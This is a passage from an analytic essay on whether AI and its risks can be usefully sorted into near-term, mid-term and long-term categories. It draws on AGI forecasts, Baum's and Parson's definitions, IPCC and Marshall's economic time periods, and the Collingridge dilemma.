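Metaculus has two relevant questions. The easier one requires a single "weakly general" system that can do various things a typical college graduate finds easy, such as the mathematics section of a university entrance test, and explore a difficult video game. The harder one requires a "general" system. It must, among other things, pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, a conversation in which judges try to tell the machine from a person, as Rose Hadshar explains in a summary of an earlier forecasting tournament. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises this definition as too strict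 in one way, because it includes robotics, which is lagging, and too loose in another, because a system could meet it without being able to do most remote jobs. 80,000 Hours also suspects that Metaculus's forecasters are unusually interested in AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a stricter standard. Its AGI has to be commercially available, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and be better than a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. In April and May 2026, the institute asked its panel when most panellists would agree that such a system exists. Both the experts and the superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) gave a median probability of 80% that this will happen before 2100. The dates in the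 bottom two rows of the table assume that it does.

| Forecaster | Event | Median date | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Near-term |
| AI Futures Project, Lifland | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 | Near-term |
| AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | About mid-2029 | Near-term |
| AI Futures Project, Lifland | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | About mid-2033 | Mid-term |
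| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | September 2027 or August 2028 | Near-term |
| Metaculus | General AI | November 2030 or October 2032 | Near-term or mid-term |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, strict definition | 2047 | Long-term |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, strict definition | 2050 | Long-term |

The Metaculus rows have two dates because readings of its list from mid-2026 differ. For the harder question, the dates are about two years apart, which is enough to put general AI on different sides of the five-year cut-off.

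Part of the spread in the table comes from the definitions. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, provided science continued undisrupted. For all occupations becoming fully automatable, their estimate did not reach 50% until 2116. The two events sound almost identical, so respondents probably reacted to the wording as well as to the technology.

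But definitions can't explain the difference between Kokotajlo and Lifland, who forecast the same milestone and share a model. A reader commenting on the group's August forecast, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), pointed out that Kokotajlo's median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI was now less than two and a half years away and that the two men's forecasts had not converged. Lifland agreed that this was "somewhat concerning".

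*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from a wider group of experts. It found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. It also found that most of the forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings that superintelligence is imminent. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic's forecast a probability of about 6%, though Redwood Research works on risks from advanced AI.

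Anyone who calls AGI "long-term" to mean it is far off therefore takes a side in this dispute, often unintentionally, as does anyone who calls it "near-term". Researchers who only want to say which problems they study don't need to take a side.

### Forecasts that change direction

Häggström wrote in 2024, after forecast timelines had been getting shorter for several years. They have not shortened steadily since. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) found that the forecasters it tracked moved towards earlier dates in 2023 and 2024 and mostly towards later ones in 2025. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

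The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) tracks two people's median forecasts for AGI. Kokotajlo's median was around 2070 in 2018, 2030 in November 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. The 2018 figure is a reconstruction, and the 2020 figure was for a "point of no return" rather than AGI itself. With cut-offs of 5 and 15 years from the date of each forecast, his median moved from long-term to mid-term to near-term in under five years. It then slipped to December 2030 before moving earlier again. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021, 2038 in January 2024 and 2031 in April 2025, and then slipped back to 2035.

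These reversals towards later dates weaken the claim that "long-term" has simply become obsolete, but they strengthen the objection that a label based on forecasts needs constant revision. A ministry that named a unit in 2018 based on Kokotajlo's AGI forecast would have needed to rename it twice by the end of 2022.

### Defences of "long-term"

A defender of the labels can say that "long-term" is still accurate if the slower forecasts are right. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is broader than the circles Häggström had in mind, and its median dates are more than 20 years away. Even if an AI company's chief executive sincerely expects AGI by 2027, other people don't have to stop using the term.

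This is a good reply to the claim that the label is plainly false, but a weaker reason to keep using the label, because a median leaves out most of the forecast. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the panel's experts give a 25% chance that it comes before 2039 and a 75% chance that it comes before 2065. Treating these figures as one person's beliefs and multiplying them by the 80% chance that AGI arrives this century gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. So even a slow forecast gives roughly a one-in-five chance or better that AGI comes before the long-term begins. Most people would not call a serious risk with those odds over 15 years a long-term concern.

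The same experts expect large effects well before their median date for AGI. On average, they gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 will be comparable to that of agriculture or the rise of humans. They may also be underestimating the speed of progress. They expected that by the end of 2026 the best system would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. In May, with more than seven months of the year left, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. One software benchmark can't show when AI will outperform every profession, but this result is a reason to take the earlier half of their forecast seriously.

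Other defenders can give up the forecast and say that "long-term" describes how long the consequences last. If people lost control of AI in 2029 and never regained it, the effects would last for as long as there was anyone to feel them, however soon the loss came. Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, often think of the risk this way. Häggström accepts their core argument for AI safety but has become less keen to use it in public, because listeners may infer that the matter isn't urgent. He would rather tell people that they and their families could be killed within years. If "long-term" describes consequences, some biased software already in use may need the label too.

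A more modest defence works on any forecast. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's abstract mostly uses the comparative "longer-term". Discrimination by software already exists and broadly superhuman AI does not, so superhuman AI is the longer-term issue whether it arrives in 2029 or 2090. But an official deciding how soon to prepare for it would learn from the label only that it comes later than something that has already happened.

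## The case for keeping the categories with precise definitions

An official who finds the term "long-term" uninformative could ask for a definition before asking for a new term. Baum (2020), in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, defines both "near-term" and "long-term". He agrees with the critics that people often use these terms without specifying what they mean. He also thinks some ambiguity is unavoidable because nobody knows how AI will develop, and that there "may be no one correct choice of dimensions" for defining the terms.

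Baum's reason is that people sort AI for different purposes. A programmer and a policymaker, for example, may need different definitions of "near-term". Parson and colleagues care most about governance, so they define their categories mainly by AI's effects on society. Baum quibbles with their wording but calls the result reasonable for that purpose. He wants to describe the dispute between presentists and futurists, so he chooses different definitions.

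Differences in purpose account for some of the inconsistency that Prunkl and Whittlestone found across five publications. Brundage was advising people on careers and Parson's group was writing about governance, so they had no strong reason to use the same test for the categories. This explanation doesn't help someone who reads one of the terms in an article whose author gives neither a purpose nor a test.

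### Six dimensions

Baum lists six properties that could put AI in order from near-term to long-term.

- Date: the near term runs from one stated year to another, and the mid-term and long term follow it.
- Feasibility: near-term AI is already feasible, and long-term AI is the hardest to achieve.
- Certainty: people clearly can build near-term AI, and long-term AI is the most speculative.
- Capability: near-term AI is the least capable, and long-term AI is the most capable.
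- Impacts: near-term AI has the mildest effects on the world, and long-term AI has the most extreme.
- Urgency: near-term AI is the most urgent, and long-term AI is the least urgent.

The mid-term falls between the near-term and the long-term on every dimension, though Baum calls the orderings for impacts and urgency arguable. He relates certainty to feasibility and impacts to capability, so his dimensions overlap, as Prunkl and Whittlestone's do.

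Prunkl and Whittlestone use "impacts" to mean how far into the future the effects reach, while Baum uses it to mean how large they are, which is closer to what Prunkl and Whittlestone call extremity. Two researchers could therefore both define "long-term" by impacts and still sort the same issues differently.

Anyone who sorts AI by the size of its impacts has to make a moral choice about which people and effects to count, and how much. Baum compares the effects of near-term AI on near-term society, mid-term AI on mid-term society and long-term AI on long-term society, and supposes that the effects are larger in each successive period. But someone who counts only people alive today, or who discounts future effects as economists often do, might conclude that near-term AI has the largest impacts. Another option is to credit each period's AI with all of its later effects. Near-term AI would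 then score higher, because any inequality that today's hiring software causes in 2060 would count towards it. Baum sees merit in these alternatives but uses the simple comparison.

### Baum's two definitions

According to Baum, near-term AI "already exists or is actively under development with a clear path" to being built and used. It needs only straightforward applications of existing techniques, not major research breakthroughs. Long-term AI has at least human-level general intelligence, and mid-term AI falls between the two. Only the long-term definition is based on capability, as the near-term one is based on feasibility.

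He uses different dimensions because the two sides of the dispute care about different things. Presentists often stress feasibility and certainty, as Ng did in his remark about Mars. They also stress urgency; the legal scholar Ryan Calo, for example, wrote of "numerous pressing challenges" in the very short term. Futurists stress capability and impacts, as I. J. Good did when he suggested that a machine far more intelligent than people could be "the last invention that man need ever make". Few people on either side define the terms by date, although Etzioni came close with his limit of 25 years.

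A single dimension would have worked for only one of the two categories, near-term or long-term. If long-term AI were defined only by how hard it is to build, it might include a program that translates whale song, which could be extremely difficult to make but have little effect on the world. If near-term AI were defined only by low capability, it would include weak systems that nobody plans to build.

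Baum considered defining long-term AI more broadly, as AI that reaches major intellectual milestones or has large and transformative effects. This definition would have covered narrow systems that put huge numbers of people out of work, an outcome that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh treat as a long-term issue separate from superintelligence. He decided against it because "major", "large" and "transformative" are vague, and because the AI of 2020 arguably already met it.

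He admits that "clear", "major" and "straightforward" in his near-term definition are vague too, and accepts that their definitions may reasonably vary with context. He doesn't say the same of "human-level", though it has proved at least as troublesome because forecasters disagree about how to test for it.

Using two dimensions also allows one system to pass both tests. If a company had a clear path to human-level AI, that AI would be both near-term and long-term. Baum knew that human-level AI might arrive fairly soon, but he gave no rule for which label should apply. The simplest fix is to let the capability test override the feasibility test.

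### Why a boundary can be arbitrary and still useful

Anyone who sets a cut-off at five years will have to explain why they didn't choose six. Climate science and economics also divide up the future using boundaries that somebody had to choose, though Baum doesn't discuss other fields that do this.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, defines the near term as 2021–2040, the mid-term as 2041–2060 and the long term as 2081–2100 in the *Preface* to the 2021 physical-science volume of its Sixth Assessment Report. These definitions let scientists compare results averaged over the same twenty years, even though the boundaries don't mark physical changes in the atmosphere and the years from 2061 to 2080 have no label. *Summary for Policymakers*, by Allan, Arias and colleagues, could therefore report that with intermediate emissions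 the world is likely to exceed 1.5°C of warming in the near term and more likely than not to pass 2°C in the mid-term.

They also had a rule that a single year above 1.5°C does not mean global warming has reached 1.5°C, because temperatures vary naturally from year to year. Someone who defines AI categories by capability needs a similar rule for a system that performs a task once in a demonstration and fails at it the next day.

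Climate scientists also separate date from severity. They project the climate for set periods, such as 2041–2060, and for set levels of warming, such as 2°C, whenever that comes. Allan and colleagues report that many regional patterns at a given level of warming are the same in every scenario they considered. AI researchers can likewise ask what society would face if AI could do the work of most professionals, and leave the timing to forecasters. Baum's definition of long-term AI allows this, although he kept a name that suggests a date.

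The comparison with climate science has limits. The IPCC applies its labels to periods, so it can describe heatwaves in every period without having to classify them as a near-term or long-term issue. Writers on AI usually apply the labels to systems and issues, which causes much of the trouble with these categories. Climate scientists can also project temperatures for an assumed level of emissions far more confidently than anyone can project what AI will be able to do.

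Economists distinguish the short run from the long run without setting a number of years for either. Marshall wrote in *Principles of Economics* (1890) that over short periods producers treat their equipment as practically fixed and decide only how intensively to use it, while over long periods they adjust the equipment to the demand they expect. JoVE, which publishes teaching material, describes the short run as "defined not by a fixed timeframe" but by the condition that at least one input stays fixed. It might last a week for a market stall and ten years for an electricity company.

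Marshall used the example of fishing to show why the distinction matters. Suppose a cattle disease makes meat scarce for a year or two and people want more fish. In this short period there is no time to train new fishermen, so the trade has to use old boats and tempt sailors to stay at home and fish, which raises the price. Now suppose that people lose their taste for meat permanently. Over the long period the trade can train more fishermen and build more boats, more cheaply because it builds so many. Unless the sea is running out of fish, the price may end up lower than it was at the start.

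A boundary between categories is worth drawing where it changes the answer to someone's question. Baum's feasibility test draws a useful boundary for a regulator, who can inspect a prototype of a system that uses existing techniques but can't inspect one that depends on an unknown breakthrough. A five-year cut-off would be useful to a legislature that needs five years to pass a law and bring it into force, because anything that arrives sooner will have to be handled under existing law. If no part of the legislature's work takes five years, a different cut-off would probably be better.

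However, Marshall's approach does not tie its periods to calendar time. *Dealing with Time in Economic Analysis* (Caldari, 2016) says that Marshall never found a satisfactory way to deal with time as it actually passes. An economist can tell a company what it could do in the long run without knowing when the long run begins. Similarly, defining AI categories by capability does not establish when each category begins.

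### Borderline cases

The words that Baum admits are vague raise the sorites paradox, which philosophers have discussed since antiquity and which is named after the Greek word for a heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one. If that is always true, a million grains are not a heap either, which is absurd. The same reasoning applies to "clear path". Engineers with no unsolved problems have a clear path to building their system, and one more minor problem never seems to make a clear path unclear. If that is always true, engineers with ten thousand unsolved problems still have a clear path, but they certainly don't.

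Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the argument. Epistemicists think there is an exact number of grains at which a heap begins, though nobody can know it. Supervaluationists think there are many acceptable places to draw the line, and that a statement is true if it is true for all of them. Others think that something can be a heap to a degree. On all of these views, a million grains, suitably piled, are a heap and one grain is not. A few philosophers have accepted the absurd conclusion that there are no heaps, but by the same reasoning they would have to deny that anyone is tall.

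A critic who finds a system on the border between near-term and mid-term has shown that the distinction is hard to apply in that case, but has not shown that it is empty. Marshall took this view of his own terms in *Principles of Economics*, where he granted that there is "no sharp line of division" between normal economic conduct and the abnormal conduct he set aside, but kept using the word "normal".

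Planners can also use the supervaluationists' idea. A planner who can't justify a five-year cut-off over a six-year one could call a system near-term only if it counts as near-term at every cut-off from three years to ten, and borderline if it counts at some but not others. If few systems are borderline, the exact cut-off hardly matters.

None of this answers Prunkl and Whittlestone's main complaint, which was about ambiguity. "Light" can refer to weight or colour, and setting a cut-off in kilograms doesn't settle which one a speaker means. "Long-term" can refer to a date, a level of capability or several other things, and is vague in each sense. Anyone who wants to keep the label has to choose a dimension as well as a cut-off.

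### What a precise definition has to state

Two people who apply the same definition can expect the same answer only if it includes five things.

- The reference date, which Baum gives as 2019–2020.
- The dimension, and what it applies to. Readers need to know which property matters, and whether the author is sorting systems, issues or periods of time.
- The cut-offs, in terms that someone other than the author could check.
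- The purpose, because this is the only basis for preferring one dimension or cut-off to another.
- A rule for borderline cases, including cases where nobody has the information that the test requires.

Baum's definitions meet this standard fairly well. He gives a reference date, his dimensions and a purpose, but some of his cut-offs are vague and he has no rule for borderline cases. The vagueness suited his argument, because he wanted to know whether presentists might take an interest in mid-term AI, and part of his answer was that their interest may fade gradually as the path to a system becomes less clear. A ministry that has to assign each system to one budget or another would need sharper cut-offs.

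The following three definitions, one each for an imaginary ministry, regulator and laboratory, meet all five requirements. They all sort AI systems and use December 2026 as the reference date. For each system, the ministry uses the median forecast that Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project published in April 2026, if there is one.

| | By date | By capability | By feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A ministry schedules new laws | A regulator decides how strictly to test a system | A laboratory divides projects between engineers and researchers |
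| Near-term | Regular use begins by December 2031 | No more capable than AI in use in December 2026 | Exists, or needs only existing techniques |
| Mid-term | Regular use begins between January 2032 and December 2041 | More capable than that, but without human-level general intelligence | Needs a breakthrough that researchers can already describe |
| Long-term | Regular use begins after December 2041 | At least human-level general intelligence | Needs breakthroughs that nobody can yet describe |
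| Borderline cases | Less than a year past a cut-off: choose the earlier category. No date available: keep on a separate list | Choose the more capable category | Choose the more distant category that many specialists support |

Each organization's rule for borderline cases follows from its purpose. The ministry would rather prepare a law too early than too late, the regulator would rather test too strictly than too leniently, and the laboratory doesn't want to promise its engineers a project that may turn out to be impossible.

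Five systems serve as examples. The first is hiring software that employers already use. The second is fault-detection software, no better than today's, that engineers plan to install in a hypothetical nuclear-waste store when it opens in 2045. The third is a language model no more capable than today's but with a mathematical proof that it will never reveal private data. The fourth and fifth are milestones that Lifland forecasts, an Automated Coder and an AI that matches top experts.

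| System | By date | By capability | By feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring software | Near-term | Near-term | Near-term |
| Fault detection for the 2045 waste store | Long-term | Near-term | Near-term |
| Language model with a privacy proof | Separate list | Near-term | Mid-term |
| Automated Coder | Near-term | Mid-term | Mid-term |
| AI that matches top experts | Mid-term | Long-term | Long-term |

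Only the hiring software gets the same label from everyone. If the ministry, the regulator and the laboratory met to discuss "long-term AI", the ministry would expect to discuss the waste store and the other two would expect to discuss AI that matches top experts, even though all three had applied their definitions correctly.

The laboratory's placements of the two milestones are judgements, which assume that specialists disagree about whether existing techniques will be enough for an Automated Coder, and even more about what it would take to match top experts. If the laboratory gave doubtful projects to its engineers instead, both systems might become near-term. The ministry's results depend just as much on which forecaster it chooses. If it relied on the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, AGI would be long-term by their median date, but mid-term by the date when they think there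 is about a one-in-five chance it will have arrived.

A precise definition lets an outsider see which choice produced the result and try another, though it doesn't make the result neutral. Definitions with many parts spell out complications already present in how the terms are used, even if they may look fussy. Marshall remarked that an economist who spells out how a word changes its meaning seems to create a complication "which in fact he has only revealed".

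### What the categories are for

The ministry uses its categories for planning. It can draft laws for near-term systems first and set a date for reviewing the rest. The laboratory uses its categories to divide labour, because engineers and researchers need different skills, budgets and deadlines. A definition serves either purpose if the people involved share it, even if nobody else would choose it.

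Categories can also help people find neglected topics, which Prunkl and Whittlestone give as one reason to divide up the field. Baum used the categories this way when he noticed how little anyone had written about the mid-term. Suppose a funder sorts its grants by capability and finds that it has funded nothing on mid-term systems. The gap may be real, but if half of the applicants defined "mid-term" by capability and half by date, it could be a result of inconsistent labelling, and a second funder could not check whether it had the same gap.

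One person can work in several categories. Lumen Learning's *Short Run vs. Long Run Costs* (2023) points out that a company makes short-run and long-run choices at the same time, so a restaurant's managers may plan the next few weeks and the next few years together. The terms describe their choices and don't divide the managers into groups. Similarly, a researcher with a precise definition of near-term AI could test hiring software and also study human-level AI without having to join a camp.

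### Readers who bring their own definition

Readers already know what "long" means, however Baum defines "long-term". Under his definition, "long-term AI could arrive in 2029" makes sense, but most people would take it for a contradiction. A reader who missed the definition might think the writer is confused, or might remember only that the AI is a long way off. This problem is more serious than vague cut-offs because it can arise even when the writer has defined everything correctly.

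Prunkl and Whittlestone describe a similar misunderstanding. Etzioni argued against Bostrom's warning about superintelligence by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. As Dafoe and Russell replied, Bostrom's argument didn't assume that it would come soon. The exchange shows how easily people read a date into an argument about advanced AI. But it is only one case, and the dispute was not over the definition of a label, so it is not evidence of how often stipulated definitions fail.

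The IPCC is a useful example because it defines its terms so carefully. Its *Annex VII* (2021) is a glossary that gives the intended meanings of certain terms in that volume. *Synthesis Report of the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report (AR6)*, by Lee, Calvin and colleagues, defines "likely" as a probability of 66–100% and prints the word in italics to alert the reader. By that definition, an event with a 99% chance of happening is likely, though in ordinary conversation the word would suggest more doubt.

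The IPCC's time labels are harder to keep track of. In the physical-science volume, Allan and colleagues sometimes print the years beside the label, as in "the near term (2021–2040)", but they also say that monsoon rainfall will increase "in the mid- to long term" without giving the dates. In the synthesis, Lee and colleagues use only two periods, a near term up to 2040 and a long term that extends to 2100 and beyond. The year 2070 has no label in the physical-science volume but presumably belongs to the long term in the synthesis. If the IPCC can't keep one set of meanings across a single assessment, AI researchers who publish separately, with no shared glossary, are unlikely to manage it.

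Marshall was more relaxed about words whose meaning shifts with the period under discussion. He thought ordinary conversation seldom needed formal definitions, because people can clear up misunderstandings "by question and answer". That works in a laboratory or a ministry, where a new colleague can ask what "long-term" means and get a quick reply, but not for someone who reads the word in a headline. For that reader, an author could replace the label with the test itself, since "AI at least as capable as a person" is only a few words longer than "long-term AI" and needs no glossary.

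## The case for a mid-term category

Until now, mid-term AI has meant whatever falls between the near-term and the long-term. *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context* (2019) gave the term its own definition and argued that more people should study mid-term AI. Edward Parson, Richard Re, Alicia Solow-Niederman and Elana Zeide, then at the law school of the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote it to introduce a set of papers from a 2018 workshop.

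### A gap between two clusters

They thought much of the commentary on AI's effects fell into two clusters. The larger one dealt with current or imminent applications, and covered liability for injuries caused by robots, algorithmic bias and privacy protection. The smaller one dealt with existential risks from extreme advances such as superintelligence. Effects that were intermediate in both timing and size lay in "a wide gap receiving less attention" between the two.

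Parson, Fyshe and Lizotte (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence's Societal Impacts, Governance, and Ethics*, attribute the gap to academic habits. Philosophers and technical AI researchers are often comfortable with speculation, and superintelligence gives them elegant theoretical problems. Most other scholars work in disciplines that discourage speculation, so they prefer subjects with present or past data. They call this explanation "a little glib", but it is plausible.

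Mid-term effects are also hard to study. As Parson and colleagues point out in the abstract of the 2019 introduction, researchers can observe how current systems have behaved, and they can assume a superintelligence has certain properties and deduce what follows. Neither method works well for an AI that might reorganise a health service in fifteen years. Parson and colleagues nevertheless suggest that mid-term effects may matter most, given how likely and large the disruptions are and how much people can still do about them.

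The evidence for the gap is fairly thin, since nobody counted publications. In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, Baum knew of only two that explicitly treated the mid-term as a topic in its own right, both by Parson and co-authors. He added that plenty of other work touches on mid-term topics. Parson's group likewise named job losses, social scoring and autonomous weapons as subjects that people already studied and that would matter more as AI spread. So the gap in 2019 was partly a lack of research and partly that researchers rarely called their work mid-term.

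### Scale and control

Parson's group distinguish mid-term from near-term AI by the scale of what it does. The AI of 2019 mostly advised or replaced an existing decision-maker, such as a doctor, stockbroker, court or company. The group attributed this to what companies could easily sell, not to a limit on AI. Mid-term AI would have a "greater scale of application", with changes in scope, complexity and integration, and could go beyond the decisions that present actors make.

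- AI could do roughly what present actors do, but at a scale that changes the effects. An example is a navigation app that grows into a system running all of a city's traffic.
- AI could decide things that no single actor decides now, because they emerge from a market or some other large network. An example is an AI that adjusts prices throughout an economy.
- AI could do things that nobody does now, either alone or through a network. Parson's group give no example, but suppose a country uses 30,000 industrial chemicals. These form about 450 million pairs, far too many to test in laboratories. An AI might predict how each pair affects human health and restrict the dangerous combinations.

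Parson, Fyshe and Lizotte describe how scale has already changed the effects of navigation apps. The apps are designed to minimise each driver's travel time, but once large numbers of drivers took the same recommended shortcuts, traffic increased on residential streets. A system that also controlled the signals and directed buses and driverless cars would affect pedestrians' safety and determine which vehicles get priority. It might also reduce some local governments' income from traffic fines. A city that adopts the larger system has to deal with these issues, which don't come up when a company sells an app to one driver.

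The economic example comes from Parson (2020), in *Max*, a thought experiment about an AI with unlimited computing power but limited data. In the version he finds most promising, markets still set prices, and Max adds taxes and subsidies to correct for costs, such as pollution, that buyers and sellers ignore. Parson thinks this could turn out well or badly. Human Progress' *AI Can't Replace Free Markets* treats Max as one of three "manifestos" and objects that such plans ignore how property, prices and profit generate the information an economy needs. This dispute supports the claim that the mid-term category has subjects of its own, because it concerns neither biased software nor human extinction.

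Parson's group distinguishes the mid-term from the long-term by human control. In their account, mid-term AI is not "self-directed or independently volitional", and people still control it to a substantial degree, though they admit that it may be unclear how much control people have in practice. Parson, Lempert and colleagues (2019) use a weaker test in *Could AI Drive Transformative Social Progress?*, where they say that AI short of general intelligence will still be under human control "at least formally".

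The difference matters for a system like Max. Suppose ministers may overrule any of its taxes but never do, because nobody understands the taxes well enough to object. The ministers have formal control, so Max passes the weaker test, but it is doubtful whether they have substantial control.

### Looking 5 to 15 years ahead

The Trust & Technology Initiative's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’*, a short essay from the University of Cambridge, instead defines the mid-term by date and argues for studying the next 5 to 15 years. This is close to how Prunkl and Whittlestone describe their own work, which is on the later effects of fairly modest systems.

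According to the essay, near-term research tends to come too late. Bias and privacy became widely accepted as serious problems only after well-publicised failures, including racial bias in software for rating parole candidates and data breaches when the AI company DeepMind worked with the Royal Free Hospital. As AI spreads into infrastructure and other important areas, repairing damage afterwards becomes less feasible. Long-term research, by contrast, deals with concerns so abstract that they give little guidance for decisions today. There may be a "sweet spot" 5 to 15 years ahead, where effects are close enough to current trends for people to prepare but distant enough not to be entrenched yet.

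This argument rests on the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them and be able to change the technology. Collingridge wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, Technology Liberation Front, 2018). By the time the need is obvious, change has become expensive and slow.

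*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) illustrates Collingridge's dilemma with his example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could predict air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. Those problems are now obvious, but other technologies have grown up around the car, and changing one means changing many. *Social Control of Technological Risks* (Parson, 2016) adds a political obstacle, which is that the people who benefit from a technology organise to defend it.

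The Cambridge essay uses Collingridge's dilemma to argue for foresight, a remedy Collingridge rejected. He thought that attempts to predict a new technology's effects were doomed, and advised people to make decisions whose mistakes would come to light quickly and be easy to fix. He would probably not have looked for a sweet spot. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, note that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma more often than they engage deeply with his work.

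Croy supports the essay better than Collingridge does. He points out that nobody can decide how much to spend on making mistakes correctable without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. He also thinks that many technologies fall between complete unpredictability and knowledge that comes too late. In 1990, for example, people could forecast the effects of electric cars much better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the original car.

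Parson also treats the dilemma as a tension that people can sometimes overcome. Regulators have controlled pollution from new technologies, for example, because they already knew the pollutants and their effects. However, he lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hardest cases, and his 2019 introduction describes AI as diffuse and weakly defined. The sweet spot may therefore be unusually hard to find for AI.

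For some products, there may be no period when legislators can act on evidence of harm before businesses depend on the product. Suppose that evidence takes three years to accumulate after a launch, and passing a law takes another two. If businesses come to depend on the product after eight years, the law arrives three years before they do. If they depend on it after two, the law arrives three years late, and legislators could have acted in time only by relying on a forecast made before the launch. In the second case, studying the next 5 to 15 years is valuable only if the forecasts are good enough to act on.

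### The medium-term AI hypothesis

Baum wanted a middle category partly to give presentists and futurists common ground. His medium-term AI hypothesis is that AI and the issues it raises are important from both perspectives during some period between the near term and the long term.

The hypothesis has two forms. The empirical form is that presentists and futurists do consider the mid-term important, or would if they thought about it. The normative form is that they *should* consider it important, given what they already value. One can be true without the other. For example, a campaigner against biased hiring software might have good reason to care about AI that allocates public money in 2035, but still take no interest.

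Baum considers the empirical form ultimately more important because he wants to reconcile actual people. But he argues mainly for the normative form, and he did not survey either camp. His paper can therefore show that the two camps have reasons to cooperate on the mid-term, but not that they would.

He expects the hypothesis to hold if enough of today's techniques or social issues persist until human-level AI arrives. Autonomous weapons are an example. Presentists worry that such weapons can't reliably distinguish soldiers from civilians, so they have a reason to study mid-term weapons, which might be able to. Futurists might study mid-term weapons too, because the weapons could contribute to an arms race to build human-level AI.

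Without continuity there may be a "dead zone", a period too hard to foresee for presentists and too insignificant for futurists. Baum thinks a long mid-term would probably have a larger dead zone. If human-level AI were 500 years away, presentists would be unlikely to care about most of the time in between. He allows for an exception if AI needs a single breakthrough that takes many decades to find, and the techniques and issues hardly change in the meantime.

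Baum looked for continuity in four areas and found mixed support.

Governance institutions offer the strongest support for a mid-term category, because they often last. The United Nations Security Council still has the five permanent members it acquired after the Second World War, and the IPCC dates from 1988. Baum thought the international panel on AI that Canada and France had proposed might last as long. Its founding documents covered near-term issues, but people interested in human-level AI could join and broaden its work.

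AI developers face a collective action problem because they may cut corners on safety to beat one another, even if all of them would be better off being careful. Baum considered three remedies and found the support ambiguous. He expected governments to play a modest part, because states are reluctant to give up sovereignty to a global regime. The owners of chip factories could demand cooperation, but most of the benefit would go to other people. Developers could also organise themselves, as some had begun to do in the Partnership on AI, but it was too early to tell whether this would work.

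Baum thought the key question about companies was whether research towards human-level AI would pay for itself along the way. If so, companies would have a financial incentive to continue even when it was against the public interest. They might also respond to proposed regulation as tobacco companies did, by funding efforts to cast doubt on the risks. Baum left the question open in 2020.

Armed forces plan over long periods. The United States expects to fly the B-52H bomber, which it built in the 1960s, through the 2050s. Analysts writing for the American military had already examined human-level AI, and Baum saw substantial potential for a military role in its development. He thought armed forces could urge caution because they want reliable weapons, but would be less cautious in wartime.

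These findings are all about society. Baum is not a computer scientist and left the techniques of mid-term AI to others. He therefore did not assess whether today's techniques will persist, although that is half of what he means by continuity.

In his best example, an institution founded now still governs AI when human-level systems arrive. If that happens, the most useful thing to do for the mid-term is to design the institution well now, which presentists and futurists can both support as near-term work. Strong continuity makes the hypothesis more likely to be true but also leaves less reason to study the mid-term separately.

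### Two boundaries instead of one

Adding a mid-term category to the near-term and long-term ones means justifying two boundaries instead of one. Baum questions where Parson's group placed each of them.

He argues that near-term AI already operates at a large scale, and that there may be no clear point where that scale becomes mid-term. He also points out that long-term AI need not escape human control, since people who study it often ask how to keep it under control. If they succeeded, Parson's criterion would class a superintelligence as mid-term while people controlled it and as long-term once they lost control. Someone planning research in advance couldn't know which category would apply.

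Using scale for one boundary and control for the other can also leave some systems outside both the mid-term and the long-term. A simple program that copied itself from computer to computer and that nobody could stop would not be mid-term, because people would not control it, but it would also be nothing like the extreme advances that Parson's group put in the long-term. The group mark off the mid-term only by "rough conditions", and they were choosing a research programme. A few odd cases hardly matter for that purpose, though they would matter a great deal to a regulator.

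### How long the mid-term lasts

Under Baum's definitions, the mid-term begins when there is no longer a clear path to building new systems and ends when human-level AI arrives. He doesn't say how many years a clear path covers, so the table below calculates the mid-term's length assuming that the near-term ends either two or five years after December 2026. The arrival dates come from the AI Futures Project's April 2026 forecasts and from forecasts by the Forecasting Research Institute's experts.

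| Assumed arrival of human-level AI | Mid-term if the near-term lasts 2 years | Mid-term if the near-term lasts 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2029 (Kokotajlo's median) | About 6 months | None |
| Mid-2033 (Lifland's median) | About 4½ years | About 1½ years |
| 2050 (the experts' median) | About 21 years | About 18 years |
| 2065 (the experts' 75% date) | About 36 years | About 33 years |

The experts gave their dates on the assumption that AGI arrives this century. None of the forecasts uses Baum's exact standard. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast AI that matches top experts, a higher standard than human-level AI, so by their forecasts the mid-term could be even shorter than the table suggests.

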